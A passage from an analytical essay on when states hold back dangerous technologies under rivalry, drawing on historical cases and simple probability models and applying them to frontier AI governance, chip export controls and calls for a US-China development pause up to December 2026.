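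Renewal can also become routine. In 2019 a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives removed the rule on edited embryos from its spending bill, and the full committee restored it within weeks. No member of Congress gains much by opposing the rule, because the people who would benefit are few and mostly not yet born. A pause is more likely to end when a large industry or many patients are waiting for what it holds back, as they were for insulin.

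### What lists of restraint leave out

Matthijs Maas has made the fullest case that restraint is more common than people think. His longlist has about 160 candidate cases, many of which he says still need analysis. The cases he describes in *Paths Untaken* vary widely. England went without mechanized sawmills for centuries because people wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. A Soviet committee cancelled OGAS, an early version of the internet. Edward Teller planned a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it was never built. States undertook or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes, and abandoned most of them.

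Many of these cases would not count as restraint in the sense used here. Weavers worked for five thousand years before the flying shuttle was invented in 1733, but they could not have decided against a device nobody had thought of. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars to drivers' belief that petrol cars were more masculine and better for touring, but weak batteries seem at least as good an explanation. He acknowledges that some projects ended because they looked unworkable or too expensive, others because of infighting, and only a few because of real concern about risks, treaties, reputation or public pressure.

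The longlist is still evidence against the claim that every promising technology gets built. Maas concludes that the record is "still better than would be expected from the perspective of rational interests". But a list of successes cannot give a success rate without the number of attempts. 160 successes would be a rate of 80% if people had seriously tried to stop 200 technologies, but only 5% if they had tried to stop 3,200.

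Failures are easy to find. The United States treated strong encryption as a weapon and restricted its export, but in 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released a free encryption program that soon spread abroad, and the government had largely given up by 2000. Governments everywhere ban recreational drugs, but chemists keep improving them. Encryption software and drugs are cheap, easy to hide, and wanted by many people, as are the failures that a reader of Heninger's post had in mind.

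The AI Impacts project has the same weakness by design. Its researchers search for cases that look like resisted temptations and then choose a promising one to study. They want to learn under what circumstances people resist, but they can't learn this from successes alone. If a public outcry preceded every case of restraint they found, the outcry might have caused the restraint, or outcries might be just as common before technologies that spread anyway.

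Maas returns to the choice of evidence in *No True Scotland*, an essay about premodern technology. He argues that historians should include surprising cases even from remote societies, since people who expect all societies to take the same path can otherwise dismiss every exception. He also describes how much of the record is missing. For example, the Kushan empire built wooden towers in what is now Peshawar that were far taller than almost anything in Rome, but lightning burned them down. His rule helps researchers find out what is possible, but not how often it happens. To estimate that, they need to collect failures as carefully as successes.

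One way to estimate how often technologies are held back would be to choose the technologies before looking at what became of them. In the early and mid-1970s, prominent scientists and ethicists wanted to stop or pause human cloning, recombinant DNA research and in vitro fertilization (IVF), which Britain's Medical Research Council declined to fund in 1971. Recombinant DNA became the basis of a large industry, and IVF accounted for 2.6% of American births in 2023. Of the three, only human cloning is still held back. Three examples recalled from memory are far too few to give a rate, but someone could search a given decade's journals, list every technology that experts asked governments to stop, and count how many are in use today.

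## What similar policies do and do not predict

Nearly every country refuses to allow human cloning, which seems to count against the view that rivalry defeats restraint. But rivalry also makes states alike, because competing states copy whatever works, as Waltz expected. By 1940 every great power had tanks and bombers, and rivalry is enough to explain that without a world elite.

Similar policies count against the rivalry argument only if they hold something back and weaken the countries that adopt them. Many of the examples in *The World Forager Elite* weaken countries very little. For instance, Hanson complains there that regulators almost everywhere block betting markets on interesting public questions, and that insider-trading laws make it hard for companies to run such markets internally. Better forecasts might make a country slightly richer, but a country is unlikely to be invaded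 because it lacks them.

Assadi's costlier example is nuclear power, which many countries restrict more heavily than fossil fuels although it is generally safer. The extra pollution increases medical spending and lost working hours. A rival that avoided these losses would gain a little every year, which might matter over centuries but would not be enough to win a war.

Poison gas is a better test case, since armies that give it up lose something useful in battle. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, point out that even the threat of gas forces enemy troops to fight in masks, which make it harder to breathe, see and aim. They argue that far more armies would use gas if only military value mattered. But armies also fear retaliation in kind, and the rivalry argument can explain that fear.

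### Telling the two explanations apart

How states react when one of them drops a shared restriction is better evidence of what drives their policies than how similar those policies were beforehand. If rivalry drives policy, the others should follow the defector. If shared opinion drives it, they should punish or shun the defector and keep the restriction, as Chinese and foreign scientists did with He Jiankui.

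Governments have responded to gas attacks both by copying them and by holding back. An 1899 declaration banned gas fired in projectiles, so in April 1915 Germany released chlorine from cylinders instead. Britain was using gas five months later. When the Syrian government gassed its own people a century afterwards, other governments did not take up gas. The United States bombed a Syrian air base in 2017 and, with Britain and France, several other sites in 2018. Opinion had hardened against gas by then, but Syria was also no threat to a great power, so the others gave up very little by holding back.

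Retaliation can make this test hard to interpret. According to Scharre and Lamberth, Hitler at first refrained from bombing British cities because he expected Britain to respond in kind, which it did after German bombers hit central London by mistake. A state that copies a defector may want to punish it or may just want the weapon. One way to tell is whether the state that copied stops when the defector does.

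Weapons that destroy satellites are a more recent case. Scharre and Lamberth count the 1970s and 1980s as a period of tacit restraint by the United States and the Soviet Union, although both tested some of these weapons. China destroyed one of its own satellites in 2007, as did the United States in 2008, India in 2019 and Russia in 2021. That looks like rivals following each other. But in 2022 the United States promised to stop such tests, and more than thirty other countries have since made the same promise. Most of them could not have carried out a test anyway, and Russia, China and India have not joined them.

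A rising threat is a harder test, because a state may then have to choose between international approval and its own safety. The countries that left the landmine treaty as Russia became more dangerous chose safety. Scharre and Lamberth partly anticipated this in 2022, when they noted that Finland and Ukraine had talked about withdrawing as early as 2014 and suggested that other countries might come to doubt whether goodwill was worth the loss of a useful weapon.

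Fear of a rival can undo restraint even when the threat isn't real. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes how Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, realised in 1939 that splitting uranium could start a chain reaction and cause an enormous explosion. He vowed to tell no one. When war broke out, he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb, so he confided in colleagues in Britain. He later left the American bomb project after deciding that he had overestimated the German threat.

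Restraint sometimes survives a rise in threat. When Russia cut its gas supplies to Europe in 2022, Germany postponed the closure of its last three reactors by three and a half months and then closed them anyway, while Belgium, facing the same shortage, decided to keep two of its reactors for another ten years. In the Second World War, the main European armies did not use poison gas against each other, though several were fighting for survival. Fear of reprisal explains that at least as well as shared opinion does, so a restraint that survives a threat is only weak evidence for Hanson's theory unless the state could have abandoned it without facing reprisal.

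Hanson's claim that policy varies more over time than between countries suggests another test. If half the world's countries had always banned a technology and the rest had always allowed it, all the variation would be between countries. It would all be over time if every country had allowed the technology until 1990 and then banned it. Human cloning resembles the second pattern, while nuclear power and genetically modified crops look more like a mixture of the two.

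But rivalry can also make countries change together. Milner and Solstad found that the concentration of power among states could alone account for roughly 20% to 50% of the changes over time in the worldwide pace of technology adoption, depending on the measure. A simultaneous change therefore supports Hanson only if competition would not have produced it. The best evidence would be many countries giving up something valuable at the same time, with no new danger and no change in the balance of power.

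### Agreement on what?

Even if Hanson is right about how policies spread, his theory predicts only that countries will adopt similar policies, not whether those policies will restrain risky technologies. Elites everywhere may come to restrain a technology because they all fear it, or fund it because they all fear being left behind.

Curini and colleagues found that copying favoured tighter restrictions during the pandemic. ECAEF suggests that this was partly because restrictions gave some people a stake in keeping them. Some countries had set up special committees that would lose their purpose when the emergency ended, a few virologists had become famous, and emergency spending had created new ways to make money.

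The same thing could happen with a technology, whether governments ban it or develop it. A ban creates inspectors and ethics boards, while a weapons programme creates contractors, specialist officers and towns that depend on a factory, so it may matter which comes first. Scharre and Lamberth note that new weapons are easier to ban in one respect, because armies don't yet depend on them and few officials will defend them. But nobody knows how useful a new weapon will be, and governments hesitate to give up something that might prove decisive.

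A small calculation shows what copying does to the odds. Suppose that five states could build a technology and that each has a 0.7 chance of holding back. If they decide independently, all five hold back with probability 0.7⁵, or 0.17. Now suppose there is a 0.6 chance that they all copy one decision, which itself has a 0.7 chance of being restraint, and a 0.4 chance that they decide independently. The chance that all five hold back becomes

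0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.7⁵ = 0.49

The chance that all five go ahead rises as well, from 0.3⁵ to 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.3⁵.

| | Independent decisions | Some copying |
|---|---|---|
| All five hold back | 0.17 | 0.49 |
| Some hold back and some go ahead | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| All five go ahead | 0.002 | 0.18 |
| Average number that go ahead | 1.5 | 1.5 |

If one defector is enough to cause the harm, copying reduces the chance of harm from 0.83 to 0.51. Copying also makes it about 75 times as likely that everyone defects, but this matters only if five defectors would do more damage than one. If a technology's harm grows in proportion to the number of builders, copying doesn't change the expected harm. Copying would be dangerous if the world could cope with one or two builders but not with five.

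Most technologies are not certain to cause a disaster if somebody builds them. Suppose that each project has an independent chance of causing one. If that chance is 90%, copying cuts the overall risk from 79% to 50%. If it is 10%, copying cuts the risk only from 14% to 13%, because at that level five builders are much more dangerous than one. So the case for valuing conformity is strongest when a single project would almost certainly cause a disaster.

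All these figures assume that copying leaves each state's chance of holding back at 0.7. That chance might change, because the decision that everyone copies could come from an unusually bold government or a frightened one. If one defector is enough, copying no longer helps once the chance of holding back falls to about 0.28. For a forecaster, the opinion of whoever the others will copy may therefore matter more than the average opinion.

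Independent decisions can cause trouble even among states with no rivalry. Bostrom and his co-authors imagine agents who all want what is best for everyone but judge it with some error. Suppose an action is harmful, with a true value of −1, and each agent's estimate of that value has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. One agent acting alone would go ahead 16% of the time. With five agents, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 58%, and with twenty it is 97%. They call this the unilateralist's curse. In one of their examples, twenty technologically advanced nations could each cool the planet by geoengineering, and the most optimistic one does so even though the other nineteen decide against it.

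Their remedy is for each agent to become less willing to act alone as the number of agents grows. In one version of the model, two agents should each act only if they estimate the action's value at more than 0.54, and four agents only if they estimate it at more than 1. This is a respectable argument for some of the conformity that Hanson dislikes. But the curse works in reverse when an action needs everyone's consent, because the most pessimistic agent then decides and good proposals fail too often. It is therefore particularly bad when any state can build a technology and any state can also veto a treaty to restrict it.

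### Might the shelter end?

Assadi accepts that modern countries keep many practices that competition should have eliminated, and cites Hanson's post. But he replies that this may be a temporary result of unusual conditions.

One of these conditions is wealth. Most people now live far above subsistence, so a society can afford policies that waste resources. But if there is a limit to how much wealth people can extract from a fixed stock of resources, income per person must eventually stop growing, and population growth could then push it back to subsistence. The other condition is fast technological change. Assadi points out that the saying "generals always fight the last war" makes sense only if the next war will be very different. While technology keeps changing, competition has too little time to weed out practices that don't suit the current technology. If change slowed, competition could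 eliminate them.

Hanson similarly writes in *Our Big Oops* that health, wealth and peace have greatly reduced selection pressures, and that "cultures hardly ever die anymore". He sees this as a danger, because an elite culture shared by the whole world can drift in a harmful direction with no rival to replace it. Differences in fertility still favour some cultures over others, but they take centuries to have much effect. A culture that started with 1% of the world's people and grew 1% a year faster than the rest would take about 460 years to reach half of the population.

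That slowness is the best answer to Assadi for forecasting. Whether governments will allow a technology in the next thirty years depends on conditions in those years, which are unlikely to include a return to subsistence. Assadi grants that deliberate choices have shaped events for centuries at a time. His argument is a good reason not to expect restraint to last ten thousand years, but it is little help in predicting restraint in 2050.

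Still, some of the conditions that shelter states from competition could disappear much sooner than others. The world would probably take generations to lose its wealth, but peace between two countries can end in a morning. Fast technological change may protect an inefficient pension system from competition, but it puts a state that refuses a decisive weapon in more danger, because a delay of five years can leave that state far behind.

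A technology could also end the shelter by itself. If a country with 1% of the world's output adopted a technology that made its economy grow 30% a year faster than the others, it would produce half of the world's output within eighteen years. Assadi discusses such uneven growth as one way a single country might become strong enough to conquer the rest. Present conditions are therefore a reasonable guide for embryo editing or geoengineering, but not for a technology that would change how quickly states can outgrow each other.

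### When restraint should survive

The cases and models so far suggest five conditions that help restraint to survive rivalry:

1. Going ahead would bring little military advantage over other states.
2. The people who decide could not keep most of the gains.
3. Few states are able to go ahead.
4. Other states would see a breach in time to respond.
5. The harm would fall on the builder too.

Military advantage probably matters most to whether states hold back a technology. The legal scholars Sean Watts and Rebecca Crootof concluded this about weapons, as did Scharre and Lamberth, who build on their work. A state that gives up a decisive weapon risks its existence. Having few rivals, or being able to see what their factories are doing, can reduce that risk but not remove it.

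When more states are capable of developing a technology, an agreement is harder to reach, and it is more likely that one of them will misjudge the risk and go ahead alone (the unilateralist's curse). *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) adds that arms control is harder to sustain when one state's defection gives others a reason to defect. Scharre and Lamberth think the treaties on missile defence and medium-range missiles worked during the Cold War partly because they needed only two parties, and collapsed when other countries began to matter.

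States can sometimes detect a breach without inspectors. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that agreements on military AI may do little for security without credible verification, but Scharre and Lamberth list several agreements that have worked without formal inspections, including the bans on gas warfare and expanding bullets. Both bans covered use, which an enemy notices at once, whereas a state that relies on a ban on development has more to fear from a secret programme.

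A larger loss from failing to cooperate can make cooperation easier to sustain, as in the games described earlier. Yet people often treat a technology that threatens everyone, including its builder, as the hardest kind to control. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) scores ten problems for how strongly they resist coordination, and gives nuclear rivalry and climate change 1,000 each and AI 3,981. The ratings are the author's own judgements. A larger loss raises the score, although the paper concedes that it can also help sustain cooperation.

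The table applies the conditions to four technologies.

| Condition | Open-air nuclear tests | Germ weapons | Landmines | Gene-edited babies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little military advantage | Yes, for states that could test underground | Yes, for nuclear powers | Only for states with safe borders | Yes, so far |
| Deciders can't keep the gains | No | No | No | Mostly, since families and clinics would get them |
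| Few capable states | Yes, in 1963 | No | No | No |
| Visible breaches | Yes | No | Use is visible, but stocks are easier to hide | Not reliably |
| Harm to the builder | Yes, from fallout | Partly, since germs can spread back | Partly, to the state's own civilians | Little, since the child bears most of it |
| What happened | The three original parties kept to the ban, and France and China stopped later | The Soviet Union cheated in secret, but few others followed | Five members left when the threat rose | No state has gone ahead |

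Open-air testing meets the most conditions, but France and China had more to gain from it because they were still catching up. A technology can therefore meet the first condition for some states but not for others. Landmines meet the fewest conditions for a country with a dangerous neighbour.

The case of germ weapons suggests that hidden violations of a ban matter less when the weapons offer little advantage. Bans on gene-edited babies have held even though clinics in many countries could try to create them, which suggests that a ban can hold even when many states have the capability, if nobody expects a military advantage.

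This fit is not strong evidence for the list, because the list was partly based on the same cases. Scharre and Lamberth's broader collection is a useful check because it includes failures. They list 44 attempts to control weapons, from poisoned arrows to cluster munitions, and rate only six as outright failures. Three more were short-lived, and several others collapsed later. But the successes include bans on putting weapons on the moon and in Antarctica, where few armies wanted them. Attempts to control how states used submarines and bombers failed in wartime, when those weapons were most valuable.

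A fairer test would apply the list to a restraint whose fate is still unknown, such as the promises not to test anti-satellite weapons. Few states can destroy satellites, everyone can see the debris, and the debris endangers the attacker's own satellites. But armies increasingly depend on satellites, so the military advantage of destroying an enemy's is growing. The list therefore implies that the promises have a good chance of lasting in peacetime, but that restraint would probably fail early in a war between two countries that had these weapons.

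## What governments have done about advanced AI

Whether frontier AI will be restrained is also still undecided. The term refers to the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. At the end of 2026, only companies in the United States and China can build anything close to them. The American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have the strongest public models. Two other American companies, Meta and SpaceX (which owns xAI), are behind them. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot trail the leaders by some months.

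The gap in computing power is much wider. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. In May 2025, Epoch had also compared the two countries and found that about 75% of the computing power in the large AI clusters it tracked was in the United States and about 15% was in China.

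Chinese companies can stay fairly close to American ones, despite having much less computing power, because better methods keep reducing the amount needed to reach a given level of capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that this amount falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, a developer with a fourteenth of the leader's computing power could match the leader's current model in about 18 months, and sooner if it learned from the leader's models or rented chips abroad.

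### From Bletchley to New Delhi

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, but no leading laboratory stopped. Governments took up the letter's concern that November at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union declared that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

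Several governments moved towards caution within about a year of ChatGPT's release. China's rules for public chatbots took effect in August. Days before the summit, President Biden ordered companies to report their largest training runs. Britain and the United States founded AI safety institutes, and in December European negotiators agreed on duties for the makers of general-purpose models. These steps came a few months after the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement likening the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war.

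Hanson's theory fits that autumn well, since officials in very different countries picked up the same concern from much the same people. But their governments gave up almost nothing. The Bletchley declaration set no limits, and two weeks before the summit the United States had tightened its restrictions on selling AI chips to China. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, one of them Chinese, promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds that they would set themselves.

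By the Paris summit of February 2025, the mood had changed. President Trump had revoked Biden's order on his first day in office, and a cheap and capable model from DeepSeek had alarmed American investors. About 60 countries, including China, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain did not. Vice-President JD Vance warned the summit against excessive regulation, while the British government complained that the statement was vague about global governance and did not sufficiently address national security.

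The missing signatures are weak evidence about restraint, because the statement would not have restrained anyone. The shift in governments' priorities is more revealing. They were again moving together, this time towards building AI faster. France used the summit to announce €109 billion of investment in AI, and the European Commission promised to mobilise €200 billion. In the same week, the Commission also dropped a planned law on liability for harm caused by AI. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

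More than 80 countries endorsed the New Delhi summit's declaration in February 2026, this time including the United States, Britain and China. The declaration was voluntary and mostly concerned wider access to AI, economic growth and trust. The American delegation signed it while rejecting global governance of AI outright. It had more signatories than the Paris declaration, but it placed even lighter demands on the countries that could build frontier AI than the Bletchley declaration had.

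### New rules in 2026

In the summer of 2026, the EU gave ordinary businesses more time to comply with its AI Act but increased its control over the companies building the most advanced models. An amendment that came into force on 27 July postponed the duties for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to December 2027 and August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review). On 2 August, the European Commission gained the power to enforce the act's rules on general-purpose models (*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, The Next Web, 2026).

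American states also put duties on those companies. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) compares New York's law with California's, and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, covers the Illinois law. The table lists these state laws alongside the European, federal and Chinese rules.

| Government | What it can do or require | In force |
|---|---|---|
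| China | Makers of many public chatbots must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms | August 2023 |
| California | Large developers publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days | January 2026 |
| United States | A voluntary framework gives the government access to top models up to 30 days before release | Ordered in June 2026 |
| European Union | The Commission can evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | August 2026 |
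| New York | Large developers publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours | January 2027 |
| Illinois | Similar duties, with annual independent audits from 2028 | Start of 2027 |

The American framework soon looked less voluntary. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the resulting system as licensing in practice, although the order disclaims any licensing requirement.

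For 19 days, the United States held back products of Anthropic, one of its own leading companies, without asking China to do the same. We would not expect that from a simple version of the rivalry argument. But the government held back only the release, so Anthropic could presumably keep building its next model.

None of the other rules in the table caps how capable a model may become either, though they let officials inspect, delay or punish. China's chatbot rules exempt research that a company does not offer to the public. The laws in California and New York define a frontier model as one that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. But Anthropic's Jared Kaplan wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer, including some that advanced the frontier. The laws may therefore miss some of the models legislators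 meant to cover.

A much larger comparison seems to show worldwide convergence. Turbov (2026), in *Beyond the AI arms race*, reports that his team at Cambridge's Bennett School analysed 1,041 policy documents from bodies such as the UN, NATO, the African Union and the G20. They found similar priorities, including accountable algorithms, data protection and retraining for workers, where they had expected competing blocs. Turbov thinks this convergence should outlast diplomatic quarrels because it comes from shared problems rather than negotiation.

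The comparison is weak evidence here. The article does not explain how the team judged whether two documents agreed, and it mentions nine bodies but lists eight. All of them are international organisations, so their documents need not match what member states do at home. Many states belong to several of these bodies, which also borrow from each other. Turbov himself notes that the G20 endorsed principles the OECD had written, which raises Galton's problem of counting one invention several times. In any case, the shared priorities do not include slowing AI down, and a government can protect personal data and retrain workers while building AI as fast as it can.

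### Slowing a rival without slowing down

The most costly measures any government has taken against frontier AI target another country's AI. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. It could do this because a few companies in friendly countries dominate the supply chain. Nvidia designs most of the chips, TSMC makes them in Taiwan, and only the Dutch company ASML sells the most advanced lithography machines. The Netherlands and Japan added their own controls in 2023.

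A small model shows what these controls could do for a country that wanted to be careful. Suppose that American companies are L months ahead, and that Chinese companies normally advance at the same pace. If the Americans slow to a fraction r of that pace and the Chinese advance at a fraction v of it, the lead lasts for

L / (v − r) months

With a six-month lead, American companies could work at half speed for 12 months before China caught up. If controls cut China's pace to 75%, the companies could do this for 24 months, and if they cut it to 50%, China would never catch up.

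Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, uses similar reasoning. In an interview reported by Finviz, he argued that cutting off China's chips would provide "the time and the buffer to deal with these dangers properly". In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, he called for slower development and asked Washington to stop sales of powerful chips and chip-making equipment to China. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) describes the critical response from China's commerce ministry.

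Beijing has reason to object to a plan that has America slow a little and forces China to slow a lot, because it looks to Beijing like a plan for America to win. Chip controls can therefore extend America's lead while making an agreement harder to reach. They also encourage China to make its own chips, and DeepSeek already runs one of its models partly on Huawei chips.

The former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo thinks American restraint would slow China even without controls. In an interview with Rodriguez and Cox, he argues that Chinese progress depends largely on American progress, so the United States should regulate at home first and then invite China to match it. If half of China's progress came from copying, halving the pace of American progress would slow China to 75% of its current pace, the same effect as the milder controls above. Nobody knows the true share, and it would probably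 fall if the Americans stopped publishing work that China could use.

The US government has not applied the controls consistently. Around the start of 2026, President Trump let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to Chinese customers in return for a 25% cut for the government, as SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic boss Dario Amodei slams Trump over ‘crazy’ decision* (2026) reports. In Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026), Amodei compared this to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Supporters replied that the sales would keep China dependent on American technology. In November 2026 the government tightened the rules again by requiring licences for the chips in overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Moonshot reportedly expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses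 access to that computing power completely.

### Washington, Beijing and the United Nations

American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither country is likely to have wanted to hand that decision to AI, so they gave up little by agreeing.

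Presidents Trump and Xi went somewhat further when Xi visited Washington in September 2026. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the visit produced a regular dialogue on risks and benefits, with its next meeting due by November, and a channel for communicating about serious incidents. It was unclear what would count as an incident or what each side would have to tell the other. The White House announced that both countries would now call the technology "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term, but *Urgent* (2026), a short report from China's state news agency, Xinhua, calls it AI.

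President Trump and President Xi did not agree to slow AI development. Trump said he would leave AI regulation "exactly where it is", while Xi called for AI to remain under human control (Mills, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*, 2026). The two governments did agree to speed up work on military crisis communications (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026).

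An incident channel can still be useful. If an AI system attacked Chinese computers by accident, a quick explanation from Washington might prevent retaliation. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in June 1963, two months before they signed the test ban, but they kept it through many years when they agreed on very little. So an incident channel is better evidence that both governments fear an accident than that either will give up an advantage.

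The UN has been quicker to set up institutions for AI than to impose obligations. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI and an annual dialogue among governments, neither of which can restrict what anyone builds. It approved the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay against. In September 2026, several world leaders used their speeches to the Assembly to call for pacing and coordination. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, welcomed these calls on behalf of the Future of Life Institute but said the situation required practical solutions.

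China often supports global rules in general terms. Asharq Al-Awsat's *China Says Supports Global Framework to Ensure AI Safety* (2026) reports that Beijing called for global regulation again on 8 December, two days after Amodei backed a pause that included China. Because China is behind, it would benefit from rules that restrained whoever is ahead, but not from rules that froze the current order. Its statements are therefore consistent with both sincere concern and rivalry, and only an offer to accept inspections of its own data centres would help to distinguish the two.

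### Companies that would slow down if others did

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, the heads of two leading AI companies said they would prefer AI development to go more slowly. Asked whether he would support a pause if every other company and country joined in, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought so. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that geopolitical rivals were building the same technology and that an enforceable agreement with them would be very hard to reach. He suggested that without chip sales to China, the competition would be between him and Hassabis, and he was confident that the two of them could reach an agreement.

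These are the preferences of players in an assurance game. But Anthropic was also becoming less willing to stop alone. In February it dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. Critics cited that decision when they signed a statement in November calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". In June Anthropic said that a real pause would need major companies in several countries, above all the United States and China, to stop together under rules everyone could verify (CNA's *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (2026)).

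Support spread quickly through the industry that summer. In July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the American government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Fortune, 2026). In September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved the problem of controlling AI well enough to continue at full speed for much longer. He expected voluntary slowdowns to become common (Sloan, *Pacing consensus*, 2026).

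On 12 September, Amodei published his essay, and Elon Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Hassabis all endorsed its direction within nine hours. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes these events and notes that nothing similar was happening in China. Amodei wrote that democracies could slow down only by as much as their companies' lead, because otherwise projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party would overtake them.

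David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, he would regard their appeal as a bid for regulations that favoured them. In China, Fudan University published an article that also looks for commercial interests behind Anthropic's proposals. These suspicions are reasonable, since strict rules can protect established companies from newcomers. But a company that only wanted protection would have little reason to warn the public that its own product might escape control.

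The companies have done much less than they have said. At the end of November, Anthropic announced that it would wait 14 days before using a new model to help build its successors. The Express Tribune's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026) reports that a week later Amodei estimated that a global pause could give researchers at least an extra year or two to work on safety, but opposed an American pause without China. A two-week delay is shorter than almost any lead, so it doesn't show what Anthropic would do if caution meant falling behind.

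### Is a pause possible, and would it end?

The historian Niall Ferguson thinks geopolitics has left little room for restraint. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, Ferguson (2026) describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers, in which the only constraints are financial and physical. The paper is dated 2 June. Ten days later the American government made Anthropic withdraw its models, so those were no longer the only constraints within the United States. Ferguson also saw little sign of an arms control agreement, and nothing since then has contradicted him on that.

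Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, is less resigned. In an essay on restraint, he imagines two countries that could each build superintelligence. For either country, the chance of human extinction is 50% if it rushes ahead alone, 60% if its rival gets there first, and 10% if neither rushes. This is an assurance game, in which each country does best to hold back if the other does too, unless it thinks winning is worth an extra 40 percentage points of extinction risk.

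Carlsmith is more hopeful about restraint within a country than between countries, because a national government can regulate all its companies, but no one can regulate governments in the same way. A cautious country that is ahead can use its head start to work on safety, which he calls "burning a lead". To gain more time, it needs other countries to slow down too. He thinks the concentrated supply chain for chips gives governments leverage, but worries that an international regime strong enough to use it could concentrate too much power.

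He adds that a player who does not believe in the danger will not want an agreement. Such disbelief may be the largest obstacle in practice. While Amodei and his rivals were calling for a slowdown, President Trump said that "very negative forces" were raising exaggerated concerns about AI, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. If he believed that, no assurance about Chinese behaviour would have persuaded him to slow down.

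The United States and China might not need to trust each other for a pact to work. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes that they agree in advance on warning signs and on enforceable brakes to apply when those signs appear. Neither side would have to slow down until both had evidence that it was necessary. But a warning sign might appear only when one side was close to winning, which is when the earlier models predict that promises will be least reliable.

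Hanson, by contrast, worries that a pause might work too well. In a 2026 post, he argued that societies afraid of a big change have "typically just blocked change indefinitely". When a reader asked for an example, he gave nuclear energy. Another reader pointed out that hundreds of reactors are running, and he replied that the potential had been vastly larger. He regards advanced AIs as humanity's descendants and does not expect them to kill their ancestors, so he thinks blocking them would be a great loss.

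One reader objects to the use of such examples by drawing on Hanson's own complaint about conformity. We can estimate what Italy lost by rejecting nuclear power because France kept its reactors. If the whole world paused AI, we would have no country to compare against to estimate what we were losing. A mistaken pause would then be harder to notice and end, so the objection may strengthen Hanson's case against pausing even though it weakens his evidence.

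Barnett was also considering open-ended restrictions in 2023, when he put the chance of a legal delay of more than ten years at 10% to 50%. A government might ban AI outright, extend a temporary pause as Germany did with its nuclear reactors, or regulate so strictly that nobody could comply. He thought a pause was likely to be extended once it began, because officials would ask for proof of safety that nobody could give. Unused chips and ideas would also pile up during a pause, so lifting it might cause a sudden jump in capability, and that risk could give officials another reason to keep it.

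More than three years later, no country has imposed restrictions like that. Barnett correctly expected calls for regulation to grow as AI became more capable. In September 2026, for example, US Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing to make the most advanced AI illegal. But the forecast's range was so wide that few outcomes could have proved it wrong, and nobody will be able to score it for years because it requires a delay of more than a decade.

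### Frontier AI and the five conditions

By the previous section's list, frontier AI is a hard technology to hold back.

| Condition | Frontier AI in December 2026 | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Little military advantage | No | Strong defences against AI-assisted attacks |
| Deciders can't keep the gains | No, since companies, investors and governments all expect to profit | High taxes on AI profits, or wide sharing of the benefits |
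| Few capable states | Yes, two | Cheaper chips, better methods and copying would add more |
| Visible breaches | Partly, since large data centres are visible but research and software are not | Chip tracking would help, while smaller training runs would make cheating easier |
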